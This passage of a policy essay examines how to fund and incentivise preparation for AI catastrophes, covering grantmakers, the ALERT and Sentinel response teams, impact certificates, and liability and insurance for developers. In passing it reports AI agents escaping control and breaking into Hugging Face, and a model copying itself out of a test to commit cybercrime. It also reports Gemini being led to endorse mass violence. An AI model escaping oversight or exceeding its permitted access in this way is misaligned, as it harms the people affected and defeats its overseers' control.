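| Funder | Paid or awarded | Promised or expected | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | About $400 million in 2025 | About $1 billion in 2026 | AI safety of all kinds |
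| OpenAI Foundation | $40.5 million in 2025, to community groups | More than $130 million for AI resilience | Partly preparedness |
| OpenAI | No figure | $1 billion | Cyber defence |
| Founders Pledge | $156,770, then about $1.2 million in early 2026 | No figure | Response plans, coordination, model tests |
| Alignment Project | No figure | More than £27 million | Alignment research |

Funding for long-term work also depends on the organisation that manages it. Four AI developers and several charities put more than $10 million into the AI Safety Fund in 2023, but the institute running it announced its own closure in June 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. A response team that relies on such a fund needs a contract that another administrator can take over.

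### ALERT and Sentinel

In 2022, *Case for emergency response teams*, which Gavin Leech co-wrote, proposed a standing team called ALERT. It would have 30 to 50 reservists with ordinary jobs, each more than 90% likely to be free for emergency work at two days' notice. They would train together for one or two weeks a year. A small permanent staff would watch for trouble and maintain a legal organisation with money in the bank, so the team could hire people on the first day of a crisis. The idea came from a volunteer research effort during Covid-19, whose organisers thought they would have done much better if they had practised together beforehand.

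By October 2022, ALERT had reported seed funding, a board and 50 candidate reservists. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders financed a large charitable fund, collapsed the next month. One of ALERT's proposers later wrote that an expected FTX grant never arrived, and that other funders turned down requests for roughly $200,000 to $500,000. He complained that they spent tens of millions of dollars on testing AI models but saw little use in preparing for turbulent periods. He thought that about $1 million would be enough to try again.

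The funders may have had better reasons than he suggests. Joel Becker, who offered $5,000 to a later version of the project, wrote on Manifund's *ALERT* page that Open Philanthropy wanted the leader of any such team to meet a very high standard, though he warned that he might be misremembering. The requirement would make sense, because a team that acts fast in a crisis can do harm before anyone corrects it.

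Funders are also short of staff. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a Coefficient Giving employee estimates that a new grantmaker would distribute more than $30 million in the first year, and says that unfilled jobs usually leave money unspent. A reader replied that he could immediately name five organisations able to use another $10 million each. The employee answered that some good organisations were waiting for a review, and that others could use more money but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard. When staff are short, a $300,000 request for an unusual team is easy to put aside, since checking it may take as long as checking one for $3 million.

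The forecaster Nuño Sempere took up the idea in late 2023, and his project became Sentinel. It received $10,000 in March 2024 and $85,000 that July, according to the *Sentinel Funding Memo* (2024). Its forecasters look for early signs of catastrophes and publish a weekly brief. The response team had a trial run during an Iranian attack on Israel, but Sempere wrote on Manifund that he was much more confident of detecting a Chinese invasion of Taiwan beforehand than of doing anything about it.

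In *Sentinel* (2025), rai and NunoSempere report that in November 2025 Sentinel had $700,000 of the roughly $1.6 million it wanted, and had put none of that towards emergency response. They priced the missing parts of emergency response at $150,000 a year for someone to lead it, $130,000 for an alert system, $100,000 for a fund that could release money within a day, and $45,000 for three drills. In July 2026 Sentinel still said on its website only that it was "potentially" looking for someone to lead emergency response.

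Donors can read a forecast every week, but a reserve team has nothing to show them until it runs a drill. That probably explains part of the difference, though doubts about quality matter too. For example, the ALERT proposer who criticised the funders likes Sentinel's forecasting but expects its emergency response to do more harm than good.

Sentinel claims that its full budget of $1.6 million would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe by about 0.035 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expected at least 0.1 points from their programme, which would cost up to $400 billion. The two estimates define the catastrophe differently, but it is hard to believe that Sentinel could provide a third as much protection for so much less money. A cautious donor could therefore fund the three drills first, measure how many volunteers respond and how quickly they make decisions, and then decide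 whether to fund the rest.

### How impact certificates work

Retroactive funding could ease the shortage of grantmakers, because a funder would examine only projects that had succeeded. In the version most discussed among AI safety donors, people trade impact certificates, contracts that record who owns the credit for a piece of work. Suppose a team wants to build a tool that finds and halts escaped copies of an AI model:

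1. A charity announces that in two years it will buy certificates for tools that pass its shutdown test.
2. The team writes a certificate that says what it will build, by when, and who owns each share.
3. Investors buy shares, and the team uses their money to build the tool.
4. The charity runs the test.
5. If the tool passes, the charity buys the certificate and the investors share the payment. If it fails, the charity pays nothing and the investors lose their money.

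*Chaining Retroactive Funders*, an article by the founders of the marketplace Impact Markets, works out when this would attract investors. Suppose a project costs $1 million and the charity gives it a 10% chance of success. The charity would expect to finance ten such projects to get one success, so it should be willing to pay up to $10 million for a project that has already succeeded. An investor who knows the team better and puts the chance at 20% would expect to get back $2 million on average for her $1 million. But if everyone agrees that a project is 99% likely to succeed, the charity should pay only about $10,000 extra for certainty. An investor who could earn 10% elsewhere would want $100,000, so an ordinary grant is better.

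Investors also won't wait long. Someone who expects to double her money but could earn 30% a year elsewhere should wait at most 2.6 years, or about seven years if she could earn 10%. The article's figure for the 30% case is eight or nine years, but it compares the profit from one success with the cost of a single project, which leaves out the failures she also had to finance. Nobody would invest if payment depended on showing that an AI catastrophe had been averted, because that could take centuries. The charity therefore has to name an earlier result, such as a shutdown test, and the certificate's value depends on how good that test is.

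### When investors share only the gains

The main objection is that investors gain when a project does good but lose nothing extra when it does harm. Suppose a team wants to release software that searches for flaws in hospital computers. There is a 50% chance that hospitals use it to repair the flaws, which is worth $10 million, and a 50% chance that criminals use it first and do $20 million of harm. On average, the release does $5 million more harm than good. But the charity would pay up to $10 million for the certificate after a good outcome and nothing after a bad one, so the certificate is worth up to $5 million before the outcome is known. If the software cost $1 million to write, investors could expect up to $4 million in profit.

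People have proposed several fixes. The table shows how two of them would change the investors' average return before the cost of the work is subtracted.

| Rule | If the project does good | If it does harm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | +$10 million | $0 | +$5 million |
| Investors forfeit a $10 million deposit | +$10 million | −$10 million | $0 |
| Investors pay for all the harm | +$10 million | −$20 million | −$5 million |

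A deposit is simple, but small teams can't raise $10 million, and large deposits would discourage risky projects that are worth doing. Compulsory insurance avoids the first problem. An insurer that had to cover all the harm would charge at least $10 million here, more than the certificate is worth, so the project would not go ahead. But someone trustworthy would have to measure the harm, and no insurer could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions.

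Betting against certificates for harmful projects doesn't help. One participant in the debate pointed out that if a harmful project has a 10% chance of earning $1 million, its certificate is correctly priced at $100,000, and anyone who bets on a lower price will lose money on average.

Denis, one of the founders of Impact Markets, proposed that funders reward only projects that looked good and safe before they began. In the hospital example, the charity would refuse to pay for the project, even if it had turned out well, because its expected loss was $5 million. This removes the incentive if investors believe the charity will stick to the rule. But the charity then has to judge how the project looked before it began, a task retroactive funding was meant to spare it, and it has to do so after hearing that the gamble succeeded.

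The founders also controlled their own marketplace and could delete a certificate or cap its price. Denis argued that ordinary prizes have the same flaw and don't routinely cause catastrophes. That is a fair point about most prizes, but they don't involve work that could help somebody attack hospitals or make a virus. For that kind of work, a funder should approve each project before any investor can buy into it.

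None of these repairs has had a real test. Impact Markets received a grant from FTX's charitable fund and ran a small contest in 2022. After FTX collapsed, the founders tried for about two years to find someone to buy certificates retroactively, but couldn't. The project became GiveWiki. The market failed for lack of a buyer, so it provides little evidence about whether investors would have financed dangerous work.

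### Whether the work would have happened anyway

Since the Hugging Face break-in, some people who advise AI safety donors have argued that much of the work donors pay for would have happened without them. AI companies already have commercial reasons to prevent embarrassing failures by their models. A donor who pays for that work saves the companies money that they can spend on making their models more powerful.

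The second part of the argument is that visible failures serve as warnings. They worry companies, governments and voters, who then put more effort into safety. As failures become rarer, people relax and the effort falls again. A donor who prevents small incidents therefore also removes warnings that would have prompted others to act. On this view, preventing a frightening but limited accident could even be harmful if the accident would have led to a treaty.

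Displacement can change a ranking. Package C on the invented fund's list returns $4 per dollar. If AI developers would otherwise have paid for half of its benefits themselves, the fund's $50 million buys only the other half, so the return falls to $2, less than Package B's $2.40.

Some evidence suggests that companies respond to warnings. OpenAI promised $1 billion for cyber defence less than two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The Straits Times also reports that OpenAI had just launched Astra, its most advanced model. The company might therefore have made the promise without the breach.

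Outside funders can also pay for work that warns companies about problems in their models. FAR.AI, a non-profit that Founders Pledge supports, found that Google's Gemini model would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, although it refused direct requests to do so. According to Founders Pledge, after FAR.AI told Google, the company built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

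The thermostat argument is weakest for work that limits the damage after something goes wrong. Paper backup procedures in hospitals don't make AI agents less likely to escape, so they don't suppress warning signs. The argument also assumes that the warnings will be small enough to survive and that people will respond to them in time. Its supporters accept that it fails once an AI system is able to take over, because the first visible failure could then leave no chance to respond. People may also die in the accidents that are supposed to serve as warnings.

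The argument that grants displace a company's own spending is much stronger when a donor pays for something an AI company needs to sell its product, such as routine tests of whether a chatbot follows instructions. Before making such a grant, a funder should ask the company what it plans to do over the next year without the money. For other preventive work, the funder can require the team to publish the failures it finds, after allowing time to fix them. Companies and governments would then still get the warning without an accident having to happen first.

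## Making AI developers bear the cost of the risk

Grants can pay outsiders to prepare, but AI developers decide how carefully to build and test their own systems. The law can encourage them to take care by making them pay for the harm they cause. This incentive weakens once the harm exceeds everything a company owns. The company is then judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay any more, however much a court awards the victims.

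Suppose a developer worth $800 billion runs a 0.1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe that does $5 trillion of harm. (These figures are invented.) A precaution that costs $1 billion a year would halve that chance, saving society an average of $2.5 billion a year, so it is worth taking. But the developer can't lose more than $800 billion, so the precaution saves it an average of only $0.4 billion a year, and it refuses. The developer would have to be worth at least $2 trillion for the precaution to pay for itself.

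### How each remedy changes the sum

The table shows what the developer would save each year by taking the precaution under different rules. Every row after the first assumes that the developer must pay for the harm even if it was careful. The rows with insurance, a bond or a priced backstop also assume that whoever sets the price can see whether the developer has taken the precaution and charges less if it has.

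| Rule | What the developer saves | What others in the industry save |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence: victims must prove carelessness and succeed one time in four | $0.1 billion | Nothing |
| Strict liability: the developer pays whether or not it was careless | $0.4 billion | Nothing |
| Punitive damages of $420 billion for each smaller accident | $2.5 billion | Nothing |
| Compulsory insurance of $20 billion | $0.41 billion | Nothing |
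| Industry mutual: five developers pay $20 billion each into a shared fund | $0.4 billion | $0.04 billion |
| Shared residual liability: four other developers of the same size pay what the first one can't | $0.4 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Catastrophe bond: investors lose $1 billion if the catastrophe happens | Just over $0.4 billion | Nothing |
| Free state backstop: the government pays everything above $20 billion | $0.01 billion | Nothing |
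| Priced state backstop: the developer pays the government for the risk it can't cover | $2.5 billion | Nothing |

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, published a model bill that would make developers of the most powerful AI systems strictly liable when those systems cause catastrophic harm. The institute argues that victims can't prove carelessness when the evidence is inside a few companies, and that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms, which can't test or repair the underlying model. Strict liability addresses both complaints, and in the example it quadruples what the developer saves, but the developer still can't pay more than it has.

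The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld raises a different objection in an abstract on LexBlog. Many injured people already have health insurance, so a developer's liability insurance would duplicate that coverage, and customers would pay for the duplication through higher prices. If strict liability made AI only slightly safer, customers could end up worse off. The objection is strongest for small, frequent accidents and matters less for a law limited to catastrophes, which ordinary policies often exclude.

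Punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation, can make AI developers pay for risks that compensation alone can't cover. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that if an AI system killed a million people, compensation would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, and after an even worse disaster there might be no working courts. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil therefore proposes that courts use punitive damages to charge developers for the risk of catastrophe when their systems cause smaller accidents that the developers can afford to pay for.

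Suppose the developer also has a 1% chance each year of an accident that does $100 million of harm and could easily have become the catastrophe. The catastrophe would do $4.2 trillion of harm beyond what the developer could pay, an expected cost of $4.2 billion a year. A court would have to award $420 billion after each smaller accident to make the developer bear that cost. If the precaution halves the chance of each event, the developer now saves the full $2.5 billion.

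That award is 4,200 times the compensation, but the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. A court setting such an award would also need to know how often such accidents turn into catastrophes, and the method fails if no smaller accidents come before a catastrophe. Still, *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), a report on American law, also recommends expanding punitive damages for catastrophic risks that nobody can insure.

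Compulsory insurance would close the gap if insurers could sell enough of it. A policy covering the whole $5 trillion would cost at least $5 billion a year, and the price would fall by $2.5 billion once the developer took the precaution. However, Trout (2025) estimates in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover. On that amount, the precaution would lower the price by only $10 million a year. Even the combined surplus of all US property and casualty insurers is only about $1.1 trillion. Compulsory insurance also depends on liability, as a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI points out, because a company that doesn't have to pay for its accidents has nothing to insure.

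A mutual is an insurer owned by its customers. Its shared fund is too small to change the sum much, but members can use it to pay for things that none of them would buy alone. Suppose $1 billion a year of safety research would halve the same risk at all five developers. Each would save $0.4 billion, so none would fund the research alone, but together they would save $2 billion. Liability can't solve this, because a developer that pays for research can't stop its rivals from using the results. A strong supporter of liability concedes this in another post for the Institute for Law & AI.

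Shared residual liability gives the other developers a much larger stake. They would save $1.6 billion a year if the careless one took its precaution, so they would have good reason to inspect it or split the $1 billion cost. But one company's accident could bankrupt the whole industry, and $1 trillion of the harm would still go uncompensated.

A government backstop can strengthen or weaken a developer's incentive to take the precaution, depending on how the government charges for the coverage. If the government pays for all harm above $20 billion and charges nothing, the precaution is worth only $10 million a year to the developer, far less than with no backstop. If the government charges $4.2 billion a year for the harm the developer can't cover, and halves the charge when the developer takes the precaution, the precaution is worth as much to the developer as to society. Governments seldom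 adjust their charges this way, and Trout notes that the American backstops for terrorism and nuclear power charge essentially flat rates.

Only punitive damages and a priced backstop give the developer enough reason to act alone, and both require a court or an official to estimate the tiny probability of a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to basing policy on such estimates therefore applies fully to both.

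### When insurance makes a company safer

Insurance can also make a company more careless, because the insurer will pay for part of the damage. Trout's framework is meant to show when insurers do enough to outweigh this effect, which economists call moral hazard. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up that could profit from the policy he recommends. He says the company didn't fund the research.

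He starts with reasons a company might take too little care even before it buys insurance. It may be judgment-proof, or it may put new features before safety as it races for market share. A company that is close to running out of money worries more about surviving the year than about a rare accident, and one that expects a government rescue worries less about any accident. Start-up founders tend to be overconfident, and managers often leave before a rare accident is likely to happen. Finally, an AI disaster comparable to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would damage every developer's reputation, but the careless developer would bear only part of that damage.

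Trout thinks these other reasons matter more than judgment-proofness for the largest developers. He concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay a $20 billion claim, but that many start-ups could not. A claim of that size is a fair test for accidents that someone might insure, but being able to pay it doesn't show that these companies would take enough care over a $5 trillion catastrophe.

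Trout then adds insurance. The more a policy covers, the more careless the customer may become. Insurers can respond by making customers pay the first part of any loss, charging safer customers less, inspecting customers, or refusing cover until they adopt a safety measure. Insurers can also fund research and lobby for stricter rules. American car insurers run an institute that crash-tests cars, and they pressed the government to make airbags compulsory. In one study Trout cites, drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer.

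Insurance reduces harm overall only if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. Trout expects insurance to work best for rare catastrophes that hurt people who aren't the company's customers. Strangers can't protect themselves by avoiding a product with a bad safety record, as customers can, and companies tend to neglect dangers they have never experienced. His AI example is a model that copies itself out of a test and commits major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down, much like the escaped agents in the hospital scenario.

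Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes increased it, while insurance against large spills and leaking storage tanks appears to have reduced accidents. These results are encouraging, but engineers understand storage tanks far better than anyone understands a new AI model.

If victims must prove negligence, an insurer can save money by helping its customer hide evidence or by keeping the industry's usual standards low. Strict liability removes most of the benefit of doing either, so Trout thinks it works better with insurance than a negligence rule does.

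### Four precedents

American insurers would not cover nuclear power stations in the industry's early days. The government made operators buy insurance and promised to pay for losses above what insurers could cover. It later phased out most of this backstop and made operators share the cost of each other's accidents. American Nuclear Insurers, a specialist insurer, now employs nuclear engineers, inspects power stations and bases its prices partly on the results. Trout wants the same model for AI. The nuclear case shows that a state backstop can bring private insurers into a market they had refused to enter.

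Insurers did not foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001, which caused ruinous losses, and affordable terrorism cover disappeared. They returned to the market after the US government agreed to pay part of any future loss. They also began to model attacks, helped by an official exercise in which they estimate the losses from a hypothetical one. But the government charges insurers nothing in advance for its support, and Trout cites evidence that this has made them less careful than insurers under similar schemes abroad.

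Life insurers already had models of epidemics and coped fairly well with Covid-19. Many insurers that covered businesses against interruptions had not considered months of lockdown, and they lost heavily.

Cyber insurance is the most disputed case. In the 2017 attacks, WannaCry cost insurers about $60 million and NotPetya about $3 billion, yet cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums that year, below the 40% to 60% they usually aim for. Payouts rose sharply in 2020 and 2021 and then fell again, which Trout attributes to the pandemic. He concludes that insurers price cyberattacks fairly well across the whole market.

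The 2017 figure may overstate how well insurers did. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that after NotPetya, insurers realised cyberattacks could produce claims on policies that didn't mention them. A figure for cyber policies alone leaves out those claims. Trout himself says that cyber insurers stayed profitable partly by excluding the worst attacks.

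From the four cases, Trout infers that insurers can price dangers they have thought of, even with little data, but fail badly with dangers they haven't. The second claim is convincing, but the first is hard to verify from profits when accidents are rare. An insurer covering a one-in-1,000-year accident would make a profit in about 99 decades out of 100, even if it charged a tenth of the right price. Decades of profit from nuclear insurance are therefore weak evidence that insurers have priced the worst accident correctly, and their inspections are better evidence.

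### The case for a narrow mandate

Developers who underestimate a danger won't choose to insure against it, so Trout wants the government to make them. He compares two possible laws.

| | The law he warns against | The law he favours |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few leading developers |
| Against what | All kinds of AI accidents | Named catastrophes |
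| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion |
| Exclusions | Allowed | Not allowed for dangers such as failing power grids or biological weapons |
| Who may sell it | Almost any insurer, including one the developer owns | Only financially strong insurers that the developer doesn't own by itself |

Under the first law, insurers would compete on price, exclude catastrophes and wait until claims came in to learn about the risk. The largest developers would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries, which would have little reason to challenge them.

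Insurers probably won't sell as much cover as the second law needs. They told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of cover at an annual price of 6% to 10% of the amount covered, but that the market would probably fail beyond $500 million. A 10% price would pay for a total loss every ten years, so it mostly reflects how little insurers know about the risk.

Trout would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, as nuclear operators did. If they refused, the government would make insurers form a joint underwriting association, a pool in which they share a risk that none of them wants. Either would be a specialist with a handful of customers and no competitors, so it could afford to inspect each developer closely, and no rival could benefit from its research for free. A mutual could also borrow engineers from its members.

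The weakness of insurance here is that the policy covers so little of the harm. In the example at the start of this section, the $2 billion policy covers 0.04% of the harm, so halving the chance of the catastrophe would save the insurer only $1 million a year in expected claims. The developer would not spend $1 billion on the precaution to get a lower premium, so the insurer would have to require the precaution as a condition of cover.

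A mutual seems unlikely to do that, because its members would be voting to spend $1 billion each to save far less. They would also want to protect the industry's reputation, but it's unclear whether that would be enough. A joint underwriting association might be stricter because it would not bear the cost of the precaution. Trout ranks the mutual higher because he expects it to invest more in preventing losses. He is probably right about cheap precautions and shared research, but the association could be better for expensive precautions.

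### The case against, from cyber insurance

In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), the insurance scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity researcher Josephine Wolff draw on the history of cyber insurance to argue that making developers pay for harm may not be the best way to make AI safer.

Cyber insurers have struggled to tell which customers have good security. They set prices largely by things they can easily check, such as a company's size and industry. Attackers also change their methods, so last year's claims are a poor guide to next year's. Both problems would be worse for AI, where the systems change faster and most of the experts work for the developers.

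The critics also found that insurers sometimes save money without making anyone safer. After a cyberattack, an insurer may bring in lawyers who keep damaging findings confidential. That makes the insured company harder to sue, but prevents other companies from learning how the attackers got in. An AI insurer that did the same after an AI escaped would hide evidence that estimators need.

Trout first replies that insurers can demand specific measures even when they can't set accurate prices. Cyber insurers made many customers adopt multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits insurers with helping to make it standard. Insurers can therefore spread a known, cheap remedy, but nobody yet has one for an AI system that evades its developer's control.

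He also argues that a crude price is better than none, because a developer that pays more as it grows will release its systems less widely. That may be true, but a price based on size is the same whether or not the developer takes the precaution, so it gives the developer a reason to do less but no reason to operate more safely.

His reply about hidden evidence is stronger. Under strict liability, a developer gains much less by concealing its carelessness, since it must pay whether or not it was careless. It could still conceal evidence that its system caused the harm, so the insurer would also need a duty to share what it learned.

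Private inspectors could also replace public ones, leaving the government with nobody who understands the technology. Trout accepts this danger but notes that insurers sometimes test a safety measure before governments adopt it, as they did with airbags. He adds that the government would find AI risk as hard to price as insurers would. This is a fair defence of insurers, but also a reason to doubt any remedy that depends on accurate prices.

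On balance, the critics are right about ordinary AI insurance, which so far looks much like cyber insurance. Their evidence applies less to a specialist insurer with a few customers and its own engineers. The nuclear precedent supports the case for such an insurer, although nuclear insurance began with a much better understood technology.

### What developers could buy in 2026

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of insurers' exposure to AI accidents comes from older policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Insurers call this unintended coverage "silent cover". If a company's AI agent deletes a customer's records, the company might have a valid claim under such a policy, or it might have to fight its insurer in court.

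Insurers have begun to clarify whether their policies cover AI, often by excluding it. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has published exclusions for generative AI, and the insurer W. R. Berkley has filed its own. A smaller group of insurers sells policies that explicitly cover AI. In June 2026, Leung and colleagues compared 14 such products with 55 threats.

| Seller | What its public material emphasises |
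|---|---|
| Munich Re | An AI model that performs worse than promised or gets worse over time |
| Armilla | False statements by AI models and wider liability for AI |
| Tokio Marine Kiln and CFC | Copyright claims and professional errors |
| Apollo ibott | Liability for autonomous systems |
| Coalition | Deepfakes and cyberattacks that use AI |

Leung and colleagues recorded what insurers say in public, which may be more generous than their contracts. Even according to these public statements, the products mostly cover mistakes by a single company's AI system. Trout reports that existing policies almost always exclude the catastrophic risks of war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure.

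The main obstacle to larger policies is that many customers could make a claim at once. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the underlying AI models for more than 80% of business deployments. A fault in one of those models could cause losses at thousands of firms on the same day. Insurance works by spreading independent losses, so an insurer that could pay $1 billion for one customer's accident might fail if a hundred customers had the same accident.

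Trout and colleagues think that policies worth billions of dollars are achievable by 2030 if insurers share incident data and agree on standards. Several of them come from insurance companies, so they know the market but would also benefit from its growth. Even Trout and colleagues expect the worst cases, such as biological weapons or loss of control, to require other institutions, possibly including a developers' mutual, catastrophe bonds and government backstops.

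A catastrophe bond would bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Investors pay in at the start and earn high interest, but lose their money if a defined event, called the trigger, happens. A trigger is easy to define for an earthquake because scientists measure its strength within hours. There is no such measurement for an AI catastrophe, and the obvious substitutes all have faults.

- The bond could pay when a developer's losses pass a set amount. Courts might need years to decide who caused the harm, and investors' money would be tied up until then.
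- It could pay when a large computing service fails for 72 hours. Anyone can check that, but a storm could cause it, and an AI-assisted pandemic might not.
- It could pay when a panel appointed in advance rules that AI caused at least $10 billion of damage. This fits the hospital scenario best, but investors would have to trust the panel's judgement about an event unlike any before it.

Suppose an AI system helped someone make a virus that a competent biologist could have made without it. Investors would say that AI hadn't caused the epidemic, and victims would say that it had. No one will buy a bond until its terms specify whether such a case counts as caused by AI. The bond's price might then provide a useful second estimate of the risk, though investors would also charge extra for their uncertainty.

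### Legal protection in exchange for outside checks

Liability and insurance can impose costs on developers, but governments can also offer them rewards. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes liability as the stick and protection from lawsuits as the carrot, which a developer would earn by accepting measures such as outside audits. The net is a fund that compensates victims regardless of who was at fault.

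A fund can pay victims quickly, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) uses vaccine and nuclear compensation schemes as models for a global fund. But Trout expects such funds to produce the worst moral hazard of all. The American oil spill fund, for example, collects the same tax on every barrel, so a careful company pays as much per barrel as a careless one. Such a fund also needs strict safety rules.

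Offering immunity as a reward also has a limit. In this section's example, the developer expects to pay $0.8 billion a year for catastrophes under strict liability, so complete immunity is worth at most that much to it each year. It would still refuse to take a $1 billion precaution to earn immunity. It would accept a $50 million audit, but after passing, it would have no financial reason to fix anything the auditors had missed.

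California's SB 813, signed in September 2026, deals with outside verification of AI developers. Its effect on their incentives depends on what legal protection verification gives them. If verification blocks lawsuits, the auditors' standards replace liability, and a weak standard could leave the public worse off. If it only counts as evidence that the developer took reasonable care, victims can still win by showing that the developer ignored a known danger. If it has no effect in court, developers gain little from it except a better reputation. A bill's legal protections often change before it passes, so assessing the law requires checking which protection, if any, the final text provides.

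California has already moved away from liability. In 2024 the governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have made some AI companies liable for harm caused by their models. SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report risks and safeguards but caps financial penalties at $1 million (Schwarcz and Wolff, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, 2025). For a company worth $800 billion, that is 1/800,000 of its value.

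*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), a study by the research organisation RAND, suggests that experts also expect little from compulsory measures. In the study, 24 US-based specialists judged 11 types of legal and policy measure over three rounds. They found most of them uncertain in both desirability and feasibility, and became more sceptical about feasibility as the study went on.

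They considered voluntary safety standards and rewards for finding and disclosing risks the most promising. They rated compulsory audits, compulsory standards and government restrictions on particular actors worst. They also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

The study is a poor guide to which measures would reduce risk most, because an effective measure could score badly just for being hard to pass. The panel was also small, and its members answered in January and February 2025, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A serious accident can make a law feasible within months. Until that happens, the results favour measures that a state or an industry can start without the federal government, such as legal protection for researchers who report a dangerous fault.

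## Getting governments to prepare before a disaster

Only a government can order an AI company to hand over information in a crisis, or make every hospital practise working without computers. Elected leaders have less reason to fund such measures if they expect to win no votes for them, and the best-known study of the question suggests that they win none.

### How American voters responded to disaster spending

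In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra studied the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each of about 3,100 counties, they collected the vote share of the president's party, the damage from natural disasters, and federal disaster spending in the three years before the election. They classed the spending as either relief, such as compensation for lost crops, or preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency planning.

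Some counties always favour one party, and in some years the president's party does badly everywhere. Healy and Malhotra adjusted for both, so they in effect tested whether the president's party did unusually well where spending had risen unusually fast.

When the government raised disaster relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there. Healy and Malhotra separately estimated that raising relief by 1% nationwide would cost about $122 million and win about 4,500 votes, or roughly $27,000 per vote. They detected no effect of preparedness spending on votes, and even the top of the 95% range for that effect was less than a sixth of their estimate for relief. Federal spending fit this pattern, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness from 1985 to 2004.

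Healy and Malhotra then tested several explanations. Projects that began and ended within one term won no votes either, which suggests the problem isn't that a later president gets the credit. Spending in the final year had much the same effect as spending over three years, so the result doesn't seem to come from voters remembering only the last few months. Larger projects did no better than small ones.

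Voters rewarded disaster relief that went directly to individuals, but not relief for shared purposes such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, which may partly explain why voters ignored it.

### Where the $15 figure comes from

Healy and Malhotra also estimated that $1 of preparedness prevents about $15 of damage, a figure that other researchers often repeat. They compared the damage in each county with preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles, and calculated as follows:

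1. Raising preparedness spending by 1% reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%.
2. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so 1% more spending prevented about $49.4 million of it.
3. That 1% cost about $6.7 million, so each dollar prevented $7.37 of damage in one cycle.
4. Flood defences keep working in later cycles, but they wear out, and money saved later is worth less than money saved now. Healy and Malhotra allowed 6% a year for wear and 4% for interest. The first cycle's $7.37 then counts as about $5, and each later cycle counts for about two-thirds of the one before. The total is about $15.

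The margin of error in the first step alone means the total could be anywhere from about $3 to $27. The $15 figure is also an average for projects that the government chose to fund. Healy and Malhotra point out that it probably chose the most urgent ones, so the next project would save less. Their data support the $15 figure much less strongly than the claim that past preparedness spending was a bargain.

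### What people say they want

Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparation and relief. The median respondent who received no further information gave 48% to preparation. In Healy and Malhotra's data, the government gave preparation about 6%.

Bechtel and Mannino found no evidence that people who have lived through a disaster want more preparation than others, whether they measured exposure by people's own accounts or by records of damage and injuries in their counties.

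Telling people what preparation costs and saves had a modest effect on their support for it. In one experiment, some people read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. People who hadn't read this gave preparation $44.4 million on average, and those who had gave it $5.25 million more. Another experiment described a dam that would prevent $20 million of flood damage. Support was less than five points higher on a 100-point scale when the dam cost $2 million than when it cost $14 million. Republicans and Democrats responded about equally to both kinds of information. A government can therefore persuade some people by explaining what preparation saves, but most opinions moved little even though these figures were very favourable.

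Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, go further and argue that voters aren't the obstacle to prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief and 20% wanted the opposite. 30% of respondents brought up prevention in their own words before the researchers mentioned it. Respondents also judged imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending. Spending on prevention increased a governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending on relief did. Most people also put prevention first in a second survey in 2023, when fewer people were thinking about Covid-19.

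They also looked at real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, state legislatures held 11 general-election referendums solely on preparing for natural disasters, and voters approved nine (82%). Over a similar period, voters approved 75% of all referendums that legislatures put on general-election ballots. At that rate, about eight of the 11 would have passed, one fewer than did. Some of the 11 also took place soon after a disaster, when support may have been unusually high.

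Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* publicised this research in March 2026 by claiming that Americans vote for candidates who put prevention first. That claim goes beyond the evidence, because the candidates were hypothetical and the real votes were on spending proposals.

Politicians may also misjudge what the public wants. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that state legislators thought voters cared more about relief than preparedness, while voters wanted more of both. According to Gilens and colleagues, people in that study who saw their state's current spending on each thought it should be about six times as high.

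### Why surveys and elections can disagree

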